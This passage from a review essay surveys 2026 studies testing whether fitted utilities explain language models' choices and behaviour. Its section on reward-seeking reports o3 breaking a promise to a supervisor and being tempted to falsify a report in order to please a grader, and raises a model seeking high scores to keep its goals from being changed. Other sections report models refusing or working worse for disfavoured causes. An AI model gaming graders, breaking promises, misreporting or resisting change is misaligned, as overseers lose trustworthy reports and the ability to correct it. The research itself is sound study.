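Some dips in the curve are compatible with the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their Thurstonian model gives each outcome a variance as well as a mean. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean of 0 and a variance of ½. A tier with a mean of 1 and a variance of ½ will be preferred to it 84 per cent of the time. A better tier with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2 will be preferred only 78 per cent of the time, because its value fluctuates more. But the model cannot produce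 a fall from above 50 per cent to below it while utility rises, since the outcome with the higher mean is always preferred more than half the time. Falls of that kind would be the strongest evidence against a fitted utility function, and the monotonicity score does not distinguish them from other falls.

### Prices on someone else's behalf

Prices allow a stricter test because they put every answer on the same scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what a customer wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They then asked two kinds of question: what is the most the customer would pay for an item, and how much would the price of one offer have to change for the customer to find it exactly as good as another?

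Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $220, she would be $50 better off with X and $80 better off with Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before she was indifferent between them. If the model instead answers that Y would have to be $20 cheaper to make her indifferent, no set of dollar values fits all its answers, and the two methods lead to different recommendations, Y from the maximum prices and X from the price change.

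Ford and colleagues assumed only that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. They let each item have whatever value fitted best, so they did not have to assume anything about how travellers weigh speed against comfort. They asked each question 15 times and allowed for random variation in the answers.

All six models failed the test, five for all nine customer descriptions and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 for four. The best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Qwen failed least often even though it had the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied so much that even large discrepancies could be due to chance.

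These were judgements about what a customer would pay, so they are weak evidence of the models' own preferences. A person with consistent tastes might still guess inconsistently at her neighbour's. The customer might be inconsistent too, since people's stated willingness to pay varies with how they are asked. And the assumption that price can simply be subtracted from value may be wrong for someone on a tight budget, to whom each dollar matters more after she has paid a high rent. The results refute a particular kind of utility function, which matters to anyone building a shopping assistant that fits such a function to a model's answers.

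### The same payoffs in another setting

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, published by the Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models' own choices in a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who wants only money should offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half. Changing the size of the pot made almost no difference to their choices.

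The fitted utilities did not hold when the researchers presented the same payoffs as a currency trader's decision about what discount to offer an institutional buyer. Offers moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models reached it. The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 advised Player A to offer about 1 per cent, but offered about 44 per cent when the researchers told it to be Player A.

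Cook and colleagues represented the models' preferences with a utility function that economists use for people who dislike inequality. For an offer p, as a share of the pot, it is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0),

where α measures dislike of having more than the other player and β measures dislike of having less. For offers up to half, this simplifies to v(p) = 1 − α + (2α − 1)p. If α is above ½, utility rises with the offer and an even split is best. If α is below ½, offering nothing is best. So no single α explains a model that firmly prefers to split the pot evenly in the game and to offer nothing in the currency trade.

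But if we estimate α separately for each setting, we can fit both choices. Cook and colleagues write that this function is flexible enough to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior" in the dictator game. It becomes testable when we estimate α in one setting and use it to predict the choice in another.

The models may have split the pot evenly because their training data described people doing so, not because they preferred an even split. Some models mentioned research on such games when explaining their offers, and Cook and colleagues think the currency version works partly by drawing attention away from that research.

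### Treating each framing as a different option

A defender of fitted utilities can reply that sharing a pot with Player B and giving a discount to an institution are different options, so α need not be the same for both. The defender could make the same reply to every result so far, for example by treating a kayak on a four-point scale and a kayak on a five-point scale as different options.

Treating every new format as a new set of options protects the utility function from refutation, but it also removes its predictions about new formats. Suppose a researcher has fitted utilities to 500 outcomes using forced choices. She would need 500 more utilities for a four-point scale, 500 more for a five-point scale, and so on, because the ones she has imply nothing about the next format. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in use can't rely on them, because users will seldom phrase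 a choice exactly as the researcher did.

However, Broome's rule allows distinctions that it can be rational to care about. Someone dividing a windfall with a stranger may think she owes him a fair share, while few people think a trader owes a bank a discount. Cook and colleagues chose settings to put more social distance between the parties, which makes people less generous too. A defender who adopts this explanation must also predict that offers will rise again if the buyer is a family in difficulty, and stay the same if the trader deals in yen instead of euros.

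Other differences between questions give an agent no reason to change its mind. For example, it can't be rational to care more about religion because "very important" is number 4 on the list of answers instead of number 1. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries.

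In a similar case, Buchanan and Foster took choices between two portfolios and added a third that nobody should want, because it had a lower return and a higher risk than either. This should not change the odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second, but it did in every model. On an index where 1 means that the odds stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, a change in the odds of about 17 per cent, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a change of about fifteenfold.

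An extra option can be relevant if it gives information about the others. For example, a guest can see from the number of apples on a tray whether he would be taking the last one. But the models had already been given the return and risk of both original portfolios, and the third added no information about them. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not. An irrelevant option could therefore change the gaps between Thurstonian utilities, and any exchange rates calculated from those gaps, without changing the ranking.

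The distinction between reasonable and unreasonable differences has some support in how models behave. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing a model's deployment context significantly shifted its choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 10 per cent. Since a change of context can give a model a reason to choose differently and a paraphrase can't, a defender of utility maximisation could include the context in the description of each option and ignore the wording, as long as they decided to do so before seeing the choices.

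The neutral midpoint is harder to classify. Letting GPT-4o answer "no preference" makes no difference to the people whose lives it is comparing, so on Broome's rule their lives should have the same utilities on both scales. But the model might care about its answer as well as the lives. Like Broome's Maurice, who minds staying at home only when it would be cowardly, GPT-4o might object to volunteering a ranking of nationalities but not to giving one when it has no alternative. If so, it should also use other means of avoiding the ranking, such as tossing a coin when a researcher offers one. Its forced choices would then partly reflect what it prefers to say, and an exchange rate based on them could be a poor guide to whom it would save.

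## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do elsewhere

Besides choosing between described outcomes, a language model can advise a user, refuse a request, or do better work on one task than on another. In 2026 several research groups tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict these other kinds of behaviour.

### Advice, refusals and quiz answers

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading language models, which they do not name, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They listed 72 entities that a user might donate to and asked each model to choose between the two in every possible pair, 2,556 in all. They turned the choices into a ranking with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players by their results against one another. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and for every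 model the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92.

Slama and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations. When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, the advice closely followed the ranking, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The ranking could have failed this test, but the test was not very demanding. Asking a model which of two entities a user should support is nearly the same as asking which one it prefers, and a ranking of how worthy each entity sounds would predict both answers. The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

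The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues repeated each request for advice up to 100 times and counted the attempts they needed to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the request involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

The results were much weaker when the researchers measured how well the models did a task. In one experiment, the user was competing in a quiz and would donate the winnings to a named entity. The model had to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test. A model that acted on its preferences should have answered more accurately when the money would go to an entity it preferred. Two models were more accurate for the entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship between preference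 and accuracy.

For one of the two models that did better, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with preference. A rank correlation measures how reliably accuracy rises with preference, not how far. The model's accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the entities it liked least to 89.5 per cent for those it liked most, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues had decided before the experiment that an effect in two of the five models would count only as weak evidence that preferences influence performance.

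They found no effect on longer tasks, in which the models used software tools to research questions or solve computer-security puzzles. But they ran these tasks for only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Training a model to be helpful may suppress its preferences when it is working for a user, or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text that can produce a ranking but guide little else. The first explanation, unlike the second, predicts that preferences will affect performance more in a model that has had less helpfulness training.

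### Working for a preferred outcome

A model that already answers nearly nine questions in ten correctly may have little room to improve by trying harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore looked for tasks on which models can do noticeably better or worse, and tested seven models.

1. They had each model choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting policies.
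2. They fitted utilities to the choices with Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian method. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.
3. They asked the model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome.
4. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and once with one from the bottom third.
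5. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman then changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference.

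| Entry | Compared with | Comparisons won, leaving out ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | One written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2 |
| Written after an appeal for maximum effort | One written without the appeal | 76.8 |
| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | One written as a "skilled" one | 61.2 |
| Written to fund a harmful cause | One written for no stated cause | 40.5 |

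Preferred outcomes also had no advantage over an ordinary prompt, winning 48.6 per cent of comparisons. The preferred side did not win more often when the gap in utility was larger. The results were similar when Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before writing their essays.

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, suggested the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and affected the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a good reply, though a model could refuse to put much effort into funding a bioweapon even if it believed the scenario was fictional.

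These utilities predicted held-out choices that had the same form as the choices used to fit them. A utility function can predict such choices very well and still be no help in predicting how hard a model will work.

### Whether the models value good work for its own sake

A defender of utility maximisation could reply that the models value doing good work so highly that the reward makes almost no difference. We can write this down and see what else it implies. Let *q* be the quality of an entry, and suppose that the chance of winning rises in proportion to *q*. Let *v* be the value the model places on quality for its own sake, *u* the value of the sponsor's outcome, and *k* the cost of effort. The model then chooses *q* to maximise

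vq + uq − ½kq²,

and the best choice is q = (v + u)/k. If *v* is 0, tripling *u* triples the quality of the work. But if *v* is 100 and *u* rises from 1 to 3, quality improves by only 2 per cent, which the judges would probably miss.

So a large *v* can explain why preferred outcomes made no difference. It should also make harmful causes irrelevant, yet they lowered the quality of the work. The defender could say that funding a bioweapon has a negative utility large enough to offset *v*. Someone could test this by first including the harmful causes in the forced choices and estimating their utilities. If a cause were only slightly worse than the other low-ranked outcomes, the explanation would fail.

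The appeal for effort is a bigger problem. A model that cares about quality above all else should need no encouragement, yet the appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Perhaps the models inferred from the appeal what kind of work the user wanted. They wrote longer pieces with rarer words after it, and a separate model judged their essays to have deeper arguments. The defender would then be claiming that the models value giving users what they ask for, rather than that they value good work in all circumstances.

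If this revised claim is right, quality should fall when the user says that a rough draft will do, whatever the sponsor is offering. The model should still write as well as it can when the sponsor will fund an outcome it prefers only if the entry loses. If the user lets the model choose between two equally demanding essays, it should choose the one that funds its preferred outcome, since it can do so without doing worse work. If it chose at random, we would have reason to doubt that the fitted utilities motivate it at all.

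The original claim may still be right about some tasks. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a similar appeal for effort did not raise the models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The models may already do their best when an answer is either right or wrong.

There is also some evidence that models may hold back from causes they reject without working harder for causes they favour. The post mentions that the preferred side did win significantly more often in the group of comparisons with the widest gaps in utility. The effect came entirely from the policies, and seems to reflect worse work for policies the models ranked low rather than better work for those they ranked high. This fits the results for harmful causes and the refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded. But the results suggested this explanation, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

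### Preferences inferred from medical decisions

Offering a model prizes from an imaginary sponsor is an indirect way to find out what it cares about. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead inferred models' preferences from their decisions about patients. Each model had to say whether a patient had a certain condition, such as diabetes or heart disease, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how likely the patient was to have the condition.

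Together, the two answers give some indication of how the model weighs different mistakes. Suppose it assigns a 20 per cent probability to a patient being ill. If the loss is 5 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm, answering "ill" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and answering "not ill" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1. The model should answer "ill" unless it can defer with a loss below 0.8. If it answers "not ill", we can infer that it treats a missed illness as less than four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues fitted the losses for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals to many such decisions, allowing for random error.

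They also asked the models what costs they would use. The costs inferred from choices matched 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while the stated costs matched 24 to 60 per cent. The two were almost equal for Llama 4 Scout, where the costs it stated for particular patients matched 60.4 per cent of its decisions and the inferred costs matched 61.3 per cent.

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues score them on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred in almost every case. A deferral cost close to zero reproduces this behaviour but reveals little about how these models weigh a missed illness against a false alarm.

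Yamin and colleagues made riskier predictions about what would happen when they changed the prompt. In some prompts they told the model which costs to use. They predicted the benefit by replacing the inferred costs with the new ones and keeping the model's probability estimates the same. The predicted and actual benefits had a correlation of 0.56, so the inferred costs helped predict behaviour the researchers had not yet seen.

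Other prompts gave the models the correct probability that the patient was ill. According to expected utility theory, this should change the models' beliefs and leave their preferences unchanged. But predictions based on unchanged utilities had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits, which is worse than making no prediction. The models behaved as if deferring had a lower utility once they were given the probability.

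Yamin and colleagues could account for most of these changes by refitting the costs to the decisions made after each prompt. The correlations rose to 0.91 for the prompts about costs and 0.75 for those about probabilities. These correlations do not measure prediction, because the new costs were fitted to the same decisions they are meant to explain. Refitting helps diagnose what a prompt changed, but someone deciding whether to use the prompt would need to know its effect in advance.

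### Whether error terms are tested

Even a utility function that fits well will contradict some of a model's choices. An analyst can also protect the function from refutation by calling these choices errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) specifies the kinds of error a model may make and estimates them together with its preferences.

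Three open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba played three games with a computer-controlled partner whose rule they knew. In one game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and chooses how many to contribute to a common fund. Contributing increases the total earnings of the pair but reduces the contributor's own. Abels and colleagues' utility function gives weights to a player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Five further numbers describe departures from maximising it:

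- how reliably the player chooses options with higher utility,
- how much it discounts later rounds,
- how often it looks only one round ahead,
- how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its last move,
- how often it picks a move at random.

Allowing for random choices makes a theory harder to refute but its predictions less specific. Suppose a player can contribute from zero to ten tokens and contributes nothing in nine rounds out of ten. If we assume that the player is perfectly selfish and never makes mistakes, every contribution above zero has a probability of zero, so a single contributed token refutes the theory. If we assume instead that the player picks at random in 11 per cent of rounds, contributing nothing has a probability of 0.90 and each of the ten other contributions 0.01. If we assume that the player always picks at random, no choice can refute the theory, but all eleven contributions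 have the same probability.

Predicting held-out choices can test a model's error terms as well as the preferences it estimates. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to three-quarters of the game scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. It generally did better than a version that allowed almost no errors, so the error terms did more than excuse choices the preferences failed to explain. It also did better than a version that allowed all the errors but fixed the preferences at those the players had been instructed to adopt, so estimating the preferences still improved prediction when errors were allowed.

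The preferences carried over to some settings and not to others. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 choice tasks, mostly standard ones from economics and psychology, in which they divided money or weighed it against environmental benefits. With no instructions about what to value, the models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings in these tasks. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's earnings and earned more for themselves than the preferences fitted to the tasks predicted. The difference persisted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness cannot fully explain it.

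Fits from one game did help predict choices in another. Without any adjustment, they usually predicted a player's move at least as accurately as assuming that the player followed its instructions perfectly. In this comparison, however, each player had received the same instructions in both games, such as to care only about the environment, so some of the consistency may come from following them. Abels and colleagues also carried over the errors with the preferences, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

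They acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from errors, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. A player might contribute little because it is indifferent to its partner or because it fails to look ahead. Their error terms rule out a player that systematically prefers its worst options, but only by assumption.

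### Separating two goals that usually agree

A more direct approach than fitting a utility function is to pick two rival goals and find a situation where pursuing each would require a different action.

Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A trained model may be trying to do what its developers intend or to get a high score, and both goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

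The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, in which the grader rewards one thing and users or the company's leaders want the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy should do what it believes the grader rewards. If the model follows the leaders, the difference between the copies should be reversed. If it acts from habit and ignores both, there should be no difference.

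The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A model could then do what the grader rewards in order to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had not learned its goal very well. That is plausible, but the result still shows that the method can give the wrong answer when a goal is weak.

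They then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want finishing | Difference |
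|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version did what the grader hypothesis predicts, and the same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also used conflicts over harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

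An analyst could not have explained every result equally well here, because the two copies faced the same options and each hypothesis implied the direction of the difference before they acted. A large difference in favour of the leaders would have counted against the grader hypothesis.

A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may not care about the grader or may have failed to recall the documents while working, as often happened in some tasks. The test also does not show why a model follows the grader. It might value a high score for its own sake, or want one so that further training does not change its other goals. To separate these motives, we would need to test the model where a high score no longer protects it from being changed.

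### Systematic and scattered failures

All of these studies look for goals behind a model's behaviour, but a model that fails to do what its developers want may often not be pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task many times and measuring how much their mistakes varied.

They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

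Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, because its average answer is 3 too high. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

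They measured this share on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, long attempts had more scattered errors than short ones, although the two were about equally accurate on average.

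The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had more systematic errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

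These results count against a simple version of the argument that capable agents will become coherent. Omohundro expected powerful systems to remove their own inconsistencies, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models make more consistent forced choices. But consistency across short answers evidently does not guarantee consistency over a long series of actions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

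A high share of variance does not show that a model has no goal, however. A poor darts player scatters darts while aiming at the bullseye every time. The measure also attributes most of the error from rare failures to variance, even if the failures are deliberate. Suppose a model fails a task with probability *p* and otherwise passes. If a failure is scored as 1 and a pass as 0, the error is *p*, the bias² is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of error from variance is 1 − *p*. An agent that betrayed its user in one run out of ten, for the same reason each time, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9.

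We can apply this formula to the late version of o3, treating its runs as repeats of a single task and a broken promise as a failure. When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. Only 13 per cent of the error came from variance, so its failures look systematic. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the error came from variance, so its failures look scattered.

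Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because variance and other errors would shrink while this bias remained. The promise-breaking task may be a case of this kind. Measuring scatter alone would not show which goal a model had learned. To find out, a researcher would still have to change which actions would serve each rival goal and see whether the failures change too.
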